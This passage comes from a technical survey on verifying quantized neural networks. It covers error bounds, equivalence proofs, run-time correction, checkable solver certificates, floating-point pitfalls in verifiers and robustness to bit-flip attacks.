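$$9(10 + e_1) - 20(2 + e_2) = 50 + 9e_1 - 20e_2.$$

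This gives the range from 21 to 79, the same range as interval analysis. Unlike an interval, the expression also contains each input's contribution to the variation, so the shared parts cancel if a later layer subtracts one sum from another.

Weighted sums stay exact in this form, but rounding and clamping do not. The obvious approach encloses the rounding first and the clamp afterward, which adds two noise symbols per neuron. Debbas and colleagues enclose both at once between two parallel lines, which takes only one:

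$$y = \lambda x + \mu + \alpha e_{\text{new}}.$$

The constants $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\alpha$ depend on which of six cases describes the range of $x$ relative to the two clamps. In every case, the strip between the lines is provably as narrow as possible. For example, if $x$ runs from −4 to 3 and cannot reach the upper clamp, the joint enclosure has $\alpha \approx 1.04$, while rounding followed by a standard ReLU enclosure would have a total error term of about 1.20.

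The constrained version adds inequalities that exclude impossible outputs. In the neuron above, the sum divided by 16 lies between 1.31 and 4.94. This range is within the clamp's limits, so the enclosure adds only $0.5e_{\text{new}}$, which widens the range to between 0.81 and 5.44. The true outputs are the integers 1 to 5, so the constrained version adds $y \ge 1$ and $y \le 5$. A linear program then computes the bounds of the final output subject to all such constraints.

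The experiments consisted of 150 runs on ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, with five radii around a single input point. The comparison is with QEBVerif's symbolic variant, and the widths are averages over all five outputs.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
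| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |
| All runs | 361.1 | 230.0 | 145.3 |
| Average time | 0.002 s | 0.382 s | 0.564 s |

The constrained version gives much tighter bounds at small radii and clearly looser ones at large radii. Its advantage also shrinks as the number of bits increases. At a radius of 6, its bounds had an average width of 5.1 at 6 bits, compared with 34.3 for the other version. At 10 bits, its bounds were wider, averaging 3.7 compared with 2.8.

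The method propagates the two networks separately, with independent noise symbols, and subtracts only at the end, so the width of its final interval is the sum of the two networks' output widths. For the weights 0.30 and 0.25, it would again give −0.30 to 0.25. At a radius of 19, the zonotope widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, probably because these sums mostly reflect how far each output can move, not how much quantization changes it.

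Debbas and colleagues also gave both networks the same input symbols, but the plain version's average width stayed at about 361. Sharing the inputs alone was evidently not enough, because the symbols added by each ReLU and each rounding were still separate. They did not compare against QEBVerif's exact stage, so the results show only how their method would perform as a quick first step.

### From an error bound to an unchanged class

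Suppose a classifier chooses class $c$, and a verifier for real-valued networks has proved that $c$ leads every other class by more than $2\varepsilon$ throughout a region. This lead is the margin. If $\varepsilon$ is an error bound for every score, then for every other class $j$

$$\hat f_c \ \ge\ f_c - \varepsilon\ >\ f_j + \varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat f_j,$$

and the quantized network chooses $c$ too. With scores of 3.0 and 2.5 and a bound of 0.2, the worst case is 2.8 against 2.7, and the class stays the same. With a bound of 0.3, it could be 2.7 against 2.8. (ACAS Xu networks choose the lowest score, which only reverses the signs.) The same reasoning applies to numerical outputs. If the original network's output is at least 5, the quantized network's is at least $5 - \varepsilon$.

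For the argument to hold, both proofs must cover the same region and every score needs a bound, but QEBVerif's definition for classifiers limits only the score of the predicted class. Although its first stage computes intervals for all outputs, its exact stage needs another query for each remaining class. QEBVerif's model also does not round the output layer. If the device rounds it, half an output step must be added to $\varepsilon$, which also rules out ties.

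The requirement of $2\varepsilon$ is often stricter than necessary. If quantization changes each score by between −0.197 and 0.118, the symmetric rule requires a margin of 0.394. But the winning score can fall by at most 0.197 and a rival score can rise by at most 0.118, so any margin above 0.315 is enough. A verifier can tighten the bound further by treating the gap between two scores as an extra output, whose weights are the differences between the two output neurons' weights. Errors in the hidden neurons that move both scores in the same direction then cancel. The exact stage only has to test whether half of the known margin is a valid $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't need to find the smallest one.

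### When the bounds are tight enough

ACAS Xu scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Paulsen and colleagues, so no margin can exceed 1. Most of the intervals above are therefore too wide to prove that the class stays the same. Even the best average width in the zonotope experiments, 1.4 at a radius of 3, would require a margin of about 1.4 if the interval were centered on zero, though some individual runs may have done better. On the ACAS Xu network that Zhang and colleagues tested, the symbolic variant's intervals averaged only 0.01 in width at 8 bits and a radius of 3, which would be narrow enough for almost any margin. At a radius of 13, the average was 5.84.

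The digit classifiers can tolerate wider bounds. The scores in Paulsen and colleagues' networks typically lay between −10 and 10. If the scores in the QEBVerif tests were similar, the 8-bit widths of 1 to 6 would be small enough for images whose top score is well above the others. At 4 bits, the network with three layers of 100 neurons had an average width of 14.9, and few images could have a large enough lead for that.

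The intervals widen quickly as the input region grows. For the classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons at 8 bits, the symbolic variant's average interval width rose from 6.2 at a radius of 3 to 263 at 6 and 2,666 at 10. Quantization itself is unlikely to be the cause, since the 8-bit version's accuracy on test images was 98.01% and the original's was 97.97%. The intervals become looser as more neurons are undecided, so a wide interval is not evidence that the quantized network behaves badly.

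Splitting the region can help when there are few inputs. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff finished after checking about 66,000 subregions, whereas ReluVal, applied to the two networks combined, needed more than 66 million. With 784 pixels, there are too many ways to split the region, so the exact stage is the better option for networks small enough to allow it. A team that only needs the two networks to choose the same class can also try to prove that directly, without bounding the error. Such a proof can succeed even if quantization changes every score a lot, as long as the changes are similar.

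## Proving that both networks give the same answer, and what to do when they do not

Quantization can change a network's scores a lot without changing the class it predicts, or change them only slightly and still switch the class. A team therefore has to decide what counts as the same answer before it looks for a proof.

### Three definitions of agreement

The quantization error bound requires equal outputs within a tolerance, so every score of the quantized network must be within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. Top-1 equivalence ignores the scores and requires both networks to choose the same class. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, add a definition that requires the same class only where the original network is confident. They measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive numbers that add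 up to 1:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_i(z) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, a tolerance of 0.2 and a confidence threshold of 90%, the definitions give different verdicts:

| Original's scores | Original's confidence | Quantized network's scores | Within 0.2 | Same class | Same class where confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 2.9 | 52% | 2.9 and 3.0 | Yes | No | Yes (exempt) |
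| 3.0 and 0.5 | 92% | 2.0 and 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3.0 and 0.5 | 92% | 1.0 and 1.2 | No | No | No |

If a controller uses the scores as numbers, the two networks' scores must agree within the tolerance. A classifier only needs both networks to choose the same class, which is top-1 equivalence. But compression almost always shifts the boundary between two classes a little, so some inputs near it change class. Top-1 equivalence is therefore usually false on a large region, and most proofs of it cover only a small neighborhood of one input. The confidence condition makes a proof over a large region possible by exempting the inputs near the boundary.

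Teuber and colleagues define top-1 equivalence in a way that accepts a tie in the second network. If the original network's scores are 2.9 and 3.0 and the quantized network's are 3 and 3, they satisfy this definition. But a device that chooses the first of the tied classes gives a different answer from the original. A query about a quantized network should therefore include the device's tie rule.

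None of these properties is easy to prove in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) showed that proving equivalence within a tolerance is coNP-complete, and the 2024 paper showed the same for top-1 equivalence. Both problems are therefore in the same complexity class as verifying a single ReLU network.

### Exact proofs on many processors

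An exact proof encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program, as in QEBVerif's exact stage. It has the variables of both networks, so the program tends to be harder to solve than a robustness query about one of them.

Extra threads barely sped up EQV, and Huang and colleagues concluded that they needed parallel methods designed for neural networks. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose such a method in *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*. It compares quantized networks with their real-valued originals, using a tolerance $\delta$. Li and colleagues describe the method as a two-level framework that divides the property into parts and distributes them over a computing cluster.

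Checking ten scores against a tolerance of $\delta$, for example, can be split into 20 questions, one for each score and each direction in which it could be off by more than $\delta$. The networks are equivalent within this tolerance if none of the questions has a solution, and a single solution shows that they are not. The split doesn't weaken the proof, but benefiting from it requires a cluster.

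### Equivalence where the original is confident

VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, encloses the values of each network in a zonotope and computes a third zonotope for the difference between them, layer by layer. If the result is too loose, VeryDiff halves the input region and analyzes each half. The method is sound but not complete.

When the property is a tolerance, the third zonotope lets VeryDiff prove many more queries. On digit classifiers with 5% of their neurons removed, VeryDiff proved 352 queries with it and 23 without it, while the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175. Without the third zonotope, VeryDiff subtracts one network's zonotope from the other's at the end, as Debbas and colleagues do for quantized networks.

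For top-1 equivalence, however, the third zonotope did not help. Computing it takes time, and VeryDiff proved fewer queries with it (885) than without it (895). Suppose the analysis shows that compression can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 0.5. If the region contains inputs on which the original network's lead is 0.1, the compressed network's lead could be −0.4, and the proof fails. A region that crosses a boundary between classes always contains such inputs.

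The confidence condition removes them. If class $i$ has a confidence of at least $\tau$, then for every other class $j$

$$(1-\tau)\,e^{z_i} \ \ge\ \tau \sum_{k \ne i} e^{z_k} \ \ge\ \tau\, e^{z_j}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

With a confidence threshold of $\tau = 0.9$, the lead is at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If compression can reduce it by at most 0.5, a lead of at least 1.7 remains and the class stays the same. An ordinary error bound can therefore prove the property too, and it is enough to bound the error in every score below about 1.1.

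VeryDiff uses the condition on the lead instead of the softmax. For two classes, the two are equivalent. With ten classes, an input whose nine losing scores are all 2.2 below the winner meets the condition, although its confidence is only 50%. The proof therefore covers more inputs than the definition requires. A successful proof is still valid, but a proof attempt can fail because of an input that the definition would exempt.

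Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that sort particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. They removed 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained the networks briefly. The regions were boxes extending up to 3 standard deviations from the mean input in each direction, and the thresholds ranged from 50% to 99.99999%. VeryDiff proved 77 of the 1,600 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On queries that both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast.

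VeryDiff refuted 1,427 queries with counterexamples. Many of these probably came from badly damaged networks, since 17 of the 40 pruned networks had lost more than 18 points of accuracy. At a confidence threshold of 99.99999%, the top output must lead by about 16, so a proof may cover very few inputs. In one of the more useful results, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons was equivalent, at 90% confidence, to a copy with 10% of its neurons removed. Without the third zonotope, it had covered only 19% of the region after 10 minutes.

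None of these networks was quantized. Teuber and colleagues left out the 16-bit floating-point networks that Paulsen and colleagues had used, because there is no principled argument that any available equivalence tool is sound under floating-point rounding. VeryDiff also has no step for rounded activations. QEBVerif's difference analysis does, so combining that analysis with the confidence condition would be a natural extension. VeryDiff's speedups were largest when the two networks' weights differed little, which suggests that the approach would suit 8-bit networks better than 4-bit ones.

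### A guarantee for most of the inputs

All of these definitions must hold for every input. SimCert, by Li and colleagues, instead guarantees that the two networks' outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other for at least a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs.

The probability is over inputs drawn at random from a box around a reference input, with each coordinate drawn independently. Li and colleagues call $\gamma$ a confidence level, but it measures neither the network's confidence nor the chance that the certificate is wrong. SimCert doesn't take samples, so its bound holds with certainty. In NPAQ's approximate counts, by contrast, the failure probability comes from the tool's own random choices.

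SimCert first computes two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks, in the same way as NeuroDiff. For a random input, each function has a known mean and variance. SimCert then bounds the probability that either function leaves the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of the inputs. SimCert uses Bernstein's,

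$$\Pr[Z - \mathbb{E}Z \ge t] \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}Mt}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $Z$ and $M$ its largest deviation from the mean. A small variance gives a tighter bound.

Li and colleagues give an example with one input variable $x$, uniform between −1 and 1. The difference between the two networks' outputs lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement on 13.9% of input values and Bernstein's on 23.6%, but the two functions themselves guarantee it on about 78%. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when $x$ is less than about −0.56. With many input variables, the exact share is harder to compute and a general inequality becomes more useful.

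The largest test used a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, pruned to different degrees. Thirty randomly chosen pixels could change, and the radius is the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which the certificate holds.

| Share pruned | Tolerance | Radius for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | Radius for 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius for 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
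| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Exempting one input in 10,000 therefore extends the radius by 9% to 20%. That seems a small gain for giving up the guarantee on the exempted inputs, particularly if someone might attack the network. The certificate is better suited to random noise, because attacks often push every pixel to its limit, toward a corner of the box, where random inputs almost never fall. With 30 free inputs, the chance that all of them lie in the tenth of their range nearest a given corner is $10^{-30}$.

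SimCert models quantization only as a change in the weights and biases. It therefore applies to schemes that keep activations in floating point, if we ignore floating-point rounding, but not to devices that round activations to 8 bits.

### Catching disagreements while the network runs

If a proof of equivalence fails, a team can still use the quantized network for the inputs on which the classes provably agree and handle the rest differently. CoMPAQt, by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, does this with a threshold on the quantized network's lead. For each class $c$, it computes the largest lead that the quantized network $\hat f$ can have on an input that the original $f$ classifies differently:

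$$d_c = \max_x \Bigl(\hat f_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} \hat f_j(x)\Bigr) \quad\text{where } \hat f \text{ chooses } c \text{ and } f \text{ does not.}$$

Whenever the quantized network chooses $c$ with a lead above $d_c$, the original would choose $c$ too. The device can check the lead with one subtraction and one comparison. In the small 4-bit example from the same paper, the quantized network's wrong answer for the input 0.7 has a lead of about 0.057, so $d_c$ for that class must be at least this large. CoMPAQt's condition concerns the quantized network, which the device runs anyway, whereas checking VeryDiff's condition would require the device to run the original network to find its confidence.

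The maximum covers every possible input, not just the neighborhood of one image. To make this feasible, CoMPAQt simplifies the mixed-integer program. An exact encoding of an 8-bit neuron would need 8 yes-or-no variables for the rounding steps and 2 for the clamp. CoMPAQt instead encloses the steps between two parallel lines, half a step above and below the unrounded value. It also adds proved limits on how far each quantized neuron can be from its counterpart in the original network. On one 12-bit network, these changes lowered the average bound from 2.50 to 0.29. The enclosure can make a bound larger than necessary, which causes extra corrections but never a missed disagreement. If the solver reaches its 1.5-hour limit, it returns a looser but still valid bound.

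The next table covers networks quantized after training. It shows how often the two networks chose the same class on test inputs, and how often the lead was large enough to guarantee that they would.

| Data | Bits | Same class | Same class guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and credit records | 8 | 96.84–99.83% | 59.59–80.75% |
| Income and credit records | 12 | 99.87–99.99% | 94.44–99.04% |
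| Income and credit records | 16 | 99.9–100% | 95.67–99.93% |
| MNIST | 8 | 98.66–99.03% | 7.10–15.0% |
| MNIST | 12 | 99.88–99.92% | 87.46–94.86% |
| MNIST | 16 | 99.99% | 98.44–99.62% |

On MNIST at 8 bits, almost all corrections are unnecessary. A single image that doesn't look like any digit can determine the threshold for a whole class.

### Two ways to correct an answer

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's main correction reruns the input at higher precision. Suppose the thresholds for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network chooses this class with a lead of 2. The lead is too small for 8 bits and probably for 12, so the device goes directly to the 16-bit network. If the lead there exceeds 1, the device accepts the answer; otherwise it runs the original network. The final answer therefore always matches the original network's.

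On average, this took 3.8 times less computation than the floating-point network. The paper measures computation by the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication costs 64 and a 32-bit floating-point one, with its 24 significant bits, costs 576. The average combines several setups:

| Training | Lowest precision | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized after training | 8 bits | 4.27 times |
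| Quantized after training | 12 bits | 3.62 times |
| Quantized after training | 16 bits | 2.21 times |
| Simulated quantization | 8 bits | 4.68 times |
| Simulated quantization | 16-bit floating point | 4.3 times |

Starting at a higher precision sometimes takes less computation. On MNIST, starting at 12 bits took less than starting at 8, because the 8-bit run was wasted on at least 85% of the images. Correction added about 10% to the computation of a plain 12-bit network, a modest increase for raising agreement from at least 99.87% of test inputs to every input. The amount of computation hardly changed when the digits were blurred, compressed or covered with artificial snow.

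However, the method needs more memory. A device that stores separate 8-, 12-, 16- and 32-bit versions needs 68 bits per weight instead of 32. An input that goes through all four versions also takes longer than running the original alone, which matters if the device has a deadline for every answer. The guarantee also assumes that the sums in both networks are exact, but the device computes them in floating point, so rounding could in principle break the guarantee for an input very close to a boundary.

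In the aircraft simulations, the corrected system reproduced the original flight paths exactly in all 10,000 encounters, whereas even the 16-bit networks had deviated from them. On average, it needed as much computation as a 9.76-bit network. Since the situation changes little from one second to the next, the system started each decision at the precision that had last been sufficient and moved to a lower one when the lead was large enough. In one encounter, it used the 8-bit networks for 41% of the decisions, the 12-bit ones for 51% and the 16-bit ones for 8%. It never needed the floating-point networks.

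The other correction is for devices that can't store a high-precision version. It uses up to four low-bit networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points, each with its own threshold. The device runs them in turn until one has a lead above its threshold. If none does, it returns the first network's answer with a warning. In the tests, 99.994% of answers came with a guarantee, and resource use was on average 4.1 times lower than with the floating-point network. That average is raised considerably by one 8-bit network, which had a reduction of about 8 times.

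This guarantee is weaker than it looks from the percentage. If the third network gives the answer, the proof shows only that its floating-point version agrees. The original network could choose another class. A team that has verified the original therefore can't transfer its results to these answers and would have to verify all four networks.

### Choosing the number of bits

A team can also look for a quantization that needs no correction. More bits usually help, but Giacobbe and colleagues gave an example of a small chain of neurons where an extra bit breaks a property, so each choice of bit width needs its own proof. If each layer can have its own width, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers, reaching 28,561 for four layers with 13 possible widths each.

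*CEG4N* (2022) uses counterexamples to narrow its search for small bit widths. A search procedure proposes the smallest widths for which the compressed network agrees with the original on a set of sample inputs. A verifier then tries to prove top-1 equivalence over the chosen region. If it finds an input that the two networks classify differently, the method adds that input to the samples and searches again. Testing on samples is fast, and the slower verifier runs only on candidates that pass. The final network comes with a proof of equivalence over that region and needs no extra work at run time. However, the method works only for networks where the equivalence proof is feasible.

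Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, preserve a chosen property, such as robustness, rather than every answer. They find which values a layer may receive without the rest of the network violating the property, then quantize the preceding layers so that their outputs stay within that set. Suppose the property holds whenever a neuron's value is between 1 and 2, and the original network produces values from 1.2 to 1.7. A quantization that moves the value by at most 0.2 is then safe. The exact set is hard to compute, so the method uses a subset of it and may choose more bits than necessary.

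### Repairing or retraining the network

Some methods change the weights and keep the number of bits. QNNRepair (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from inputs that the original network classifies correctly and the quantized one does not. It identifies the neurons most closely associated with these errors and uses linear programming to find new weights for them. The constraints require the quantized network to classify the failing examples correctly and to keep classifying correctly those it already got right. This takes far less computation than an equivalence proof and can be applied to much larger networks, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs. A team using it still has to verify the repaired network, including any rounding of the new weights.

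Training can also make the proof easier. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) introduced quantization-aware interval bound propagation, which computes intervals for all neurons at every training step and accounts for rounding. If the right class scores between 5 and 9 on the permitted inputs and a rival scores between 3 and 6, interval analysis can't prove robustness because the intervals overlap. Training then raises the lower bound of 5 and reduces the upper bound of 6 until they no longer do. As with gradient attacks on quantized networks, the gradient calculation treats rounding as if it changed nothing.

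A network trained this way can often be verified with a quick interval analysis instead of hours of solving. It is usually less accurate, as with Jia and Rinard's binarized networks. Training also produces a new network that may give different answers from the old one, so it is a better fit for a team that needs robustness than for one that must reproduce an approved network's answers.

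## Checking the verifier's answer

A verifier reports either a counterexample or that none exists. Anyone with the device can test a counterexample, but a claim that none exists can be checked only if the solver outputs evidence for it.

### Replaying a counterexample

An engineer should run the counterexample on the device and compare the integers after every layer with those in the solver's solution. For the small network with inputs 10 and 2, the solver's values are 3 and 17 in the hidden layer and 8 and 10 at the output. If the device gives 3 and 16 in the hidden layer, the disagreement starts at the second hidden neuron.

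| Integers match | Device violates the property | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The counterexample is real |
| Yes | No | The query states the property wrongly, for instance the tie rule |
| No | Yes | The violation is real, but the model or the solver is wrong, so earlier proofs are in doubt too |
| No | No | The model or the solver is wrong |

An engineer can tell a wrong model from a wrong solver by running the written definition of the arithmetic on the same input in an ordinary program. If the program's output matches the device's but not the solver's, the solver or the encoding is wrong. Optimizers may return 9.9999998 for a pixel that should be 10, so the engineer has to round the inputs before running the program.

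### Proofs that an independent program can check

When a SAT solver finds no solution, it can write down its reasoning as a list of clauses, each of which follows from earlier ones. The LRAT format also names the earlier clauses that each step needs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

$$(1)\ x \lor y, \quad (2)\ x \lor \neg y, \quad (3)\ \neg x \lor y, \quad (4)\ \neg x \lor \neg y.$$

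Step 5 adds the clause $x$, with the hint "1, 2". If $x$ were false, clause 1 would force $y$ to be true, and clause 2 would then fail. Step 6 adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes $x$ true, clause 3 makes $y$ true, and clause 4 then fails. The checker follows the hints instead of searching, so it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct.

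Checking the answer to a bit-vector query must also cover bit-blasting, where the solver could make a mistake. Philipp's system, whose code and proofs AI agents wrote, covers this step. It translates the query with a procedure proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, has a SAT solver produce an LRAT proof, and replays that proof in a verified checker. It certified that 80 of 81 bit-vector queries from program verification have no solution, and the remaining query does have one. The system supports multiplication, shifts, extraction and extension, which are the main operations in a network's bit-vector formula. However, its parser is built for the queries of one program verifier, so network queries might need a new one. The proofs could also be very large, since the SAT proofs in Philipp's tests ran to 4.6 GB.

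Such checks are worthwhile because solvers do give wrong answers. Philipp found that Boolector 3.2.4 and Bitwuzla 0.9.1 mishandle simultaneous definitions. Suppose $x$ is 1 and a formula simultaneously redefines $x$ as 2 and defines $y$ as $x$. The language standard makes $y$ equal to 1, but these solvers can use the new $x$ and make it 2. As a result, they reported a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable, which in verification would be a false proof. Bitwuzla 0.10.0 fixes the error. Boolector, which produced most of the published bit-vector results on digit classifiers, is no longer maintained. Nothing suggests that those formulas reused names in this way, but a checked proof would rule out a wrong answer.

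Proof checkers can be wrong too. One that comes with the widely used tool drat-trim accepted an empty clause with no hints, and so passed a false proof that a satisfiable formula had no solution. Philipp also describes a solver, Sundance, that ignored the commands for withdrawing assumptions. Its proof was valid, but for a different problem than the one it was given. The same can happen with a network if someone forgets to transpose a weight matrix, because the checker tests the proof only against the formula, not against the network.

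### How a tolerance blurs a rounding boundary

Commercial integer optimizers compute in floating point, and their tolerance for small violations is a problem for rounding, where a tiny difference decides between two integers. The integer program rounds $z$ to $y$ with the constraints

$$y - 0.5 \le z, \qquad z + \varepsilon \le y + 0.5,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ stands in for a strict inequality. Suppose the tolerance is $10^{-6}$. The first four rows below use the neuron with weights 9 and −20, whose sum is 40 for inputs 20 and 7, and 39 for inputs 11 and 3. The last row uses a general rescaling factor of 0.0999999 and a sum of 5.

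| $z$ | Correct output | $\varepsilon$ | Outputs the optimizer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/16 = 2.5 | 3 | $10^{-7}$ | 2 and 3 |
| 40/16 = 2.5 | 3 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 39/16 = 2.4375 | 2 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 39/16 = 2.4375 | 2 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.4999995 | 0 | $10^{-5}$ | 1 |

In the first row, an output of 2 violates the second constraint by only $10^{-7}$, so the optimizer accepts it. This can produce a false counterexample, which a replay would expose. The errors in the fourth and fifth rows are more dangerous, because the optimizer rejects the correct output. If the only attack depends on that output, the optimizer may report that no attack exists.

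Huang and colleagues point out that the sum inside their formula is always a whole number, so one can choose a suitable $\varepsilon$ from the rescaling factor. In the last row, though, no $\varepsilon$ works, because the value is so close to the boundary that the optimizer always accepts an output of 1. If the rescaling factor is arbitrary and a sum can take a million values, the closest one will typically be about a millionth from a boundary. A reviewer of such a proof should therefore ask for the smallest possible distance to a boundary and compare it with the tolerance.

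The large constant $M$ in the clamp constraints causes a similar problem. If the optimizer treats a yes-or-no variable $b = 10^{-6}$ as 0 and $M$ is 1,000,000, the constraint $y \le Mb$ lets a neuron that should output 0 output 1.

### A verifier that missed every attack

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that floating-point error can badly mislead a verifier that is complete in theory. They attacked MIPVerify, which turns a real-valued network into a mixed-integer program. Their network contains a neuron that adds $\omega$, $-\omega$ and 1, where $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but a solver that adds it earlier gets 0 because $\omega + 1$ rounds to $\omega$. The neuron works as a switch, so a solver that gets 0 analyzes a network in which the switch is always off.

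MIPVerify was run on 8,500 settings of this network with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. It reported every time that there was no attack, but an attack existed in every case.

Zombori and colleagues then built the switch into a digit classifier as a backdoor. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier outputs the next digit. The permitted change was 0.1, enough to attack every image, so the true error rate was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier. Spreading the huge weights over 20 or 50 layers made them harder to spot, and the attack still usually worked.

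One defense is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This disables the backdoor about half the time. In one case where the backdoor survived, the verifier found it on 98.3% of the test images.

This attack would not work on an 8-bit network because an 8-bit weight can't store $2^{54}$, and clamping keeps large values from building up over several layers. But the error was in the solver's arithmetic, and verifiers for quantized networks use the same solvers and also involve rescaling factors and large constants.

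### Exact integer solvers

Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) write in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that floating-point solvers can't, by design, produce certificates that others can verify. Version 10.0 of SCIP, an open-source optimizer, adds a mode that solves mixed-integer linear programs exactly, with rational numbers, so $\varepsilon$ no longer has to exceed a tolerance.

SCIP can also write a certificate in the VIPR format, which allows three kinds of argument. The first adds up known inequalities, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. The second rounds a bound on a whole-number expression, so that "at most 2.5" becomes "at most 2". The third splits the problem into cases that cover every possibility.

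The earlier proof that the second class of the small network always wins needs only the first kind. It adds the bound $h_1 \ge 0$ to twice the bound $h_2 \ge 9$, which gives $h_1 + 2h_2 \ge 18$, whereas the first class could win or tie only if this sum were below 16. The multipliers 1 and 2 are the evidence for this step, and anyone can check it by hand. (A full certificate would also have to derive the two bounds.)

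SCIP is slower in exact mode. On standard optimization problems with a two-hour limit, SCIP solved 350 runs in at least one of three modes. The default mode solved 342 of them, while the exact mode solved 161 and took about 11 times as long on average. There are two checkers for the certificates, one of them formally verified.

The certificate also does not cover presolving, the stage in which SCIP simplifies the problem. Hojny and colleagues and *RPX* (2026) describe a way to certify presolving separately, but only for programs whose variables are all 0 or 1. Most encodings of quantized networks also have variables that can take more than two values, such as those for pixels.

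A certificate's size can also be an obstacle. In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026), the certificate for a hard mathematical problem would have exceeded 1 TB if SCIP had solved the problem in one piece. The researchers split it into 38 parts and checked all the certificates in 1,970 seconds of processor time, but no certificate yet covers the split itself.

For real-valued networks, Marabou can already produce proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes them as trees in which each branch is a case split and each leaf has a list of multipliers like the 1 and 2 above. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes exact rational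 certificates so that users don't have to trust the solver.

Nobody seems to have published a checkable certificate for a quantized network with more than one bit. The necessary components exist for both encodings, so the remaining obstacles are probably engineering and proof size. Until such certificates exist, a team can test its verifier on problems with known answers. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) does this for real-valued networks by hiding counterexamples in them. For a tiny quantized network, a team can find the correct answer by running every permitted input.

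### Questions to ask about a certificate

Even a perfectly checked proof covers only the statement that someone gave the solver. These questions help to find out what that statement was:

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Which arithmetic does the proof assume? | The device may round 2.5 to 2 where the model rounds it to 3 |
| Which inputs does the region contain? | A lower bound of 0 − 1 can wrap around to 255 and leave the region empty |
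| How many regions did the team check? | Robustness around 100 images proves nothing about the next image |
| What share of the queries timed out? | The reported success rate may leave them out |
| Which steps lie outside the proof? | File conversion, presolving or a split into parts may contain an error |
| Does the proof assume that the stored weights never change? | A memory fault can turn the network into a different one |

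The share of images proved robust can depend heavily on whether timeouts are counted. On its largest network, with a permitted change of 8, EQV proved 16% of all images robust, but 89% of the images it decided.

### When bits of the stored weights flip

Ordinary certificates assume that the weights in memory are the ones the verifier analyzed. An attacker can break this assumption with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighboring rows. For example, flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43.

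Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier to prove that a property still holds when an attacker flips up to a chosen number of bits in a single weight or bias. A network with 52,460 8-bit parameters has about 420,000 possible single-bit flips, so verifying each altered network separately would take too long.

BFAVerifier instead analyzes many flips of a parameter at once. For example, a single flip can turn a weight of 85 into 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93, 117 or −43. BFAVerifier replaces the weight with the range from 21 to 117, computes bounds on the outputs that hold for every value in that range, and analyzes −43 separately. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the range and tries again. At 8 bits, BFAVerifier took about 15 hours of GPU time for the whole test set, compared with 488 hours for checking every flip separately. Both methods proved almost exactly the same parameters safe.

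The remaining parameters go into a mixed-integer program for Gurobi. The program has a binary variable for each possible altered value, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. A solution consists of an altered parameter and an input on which the altered network fails.

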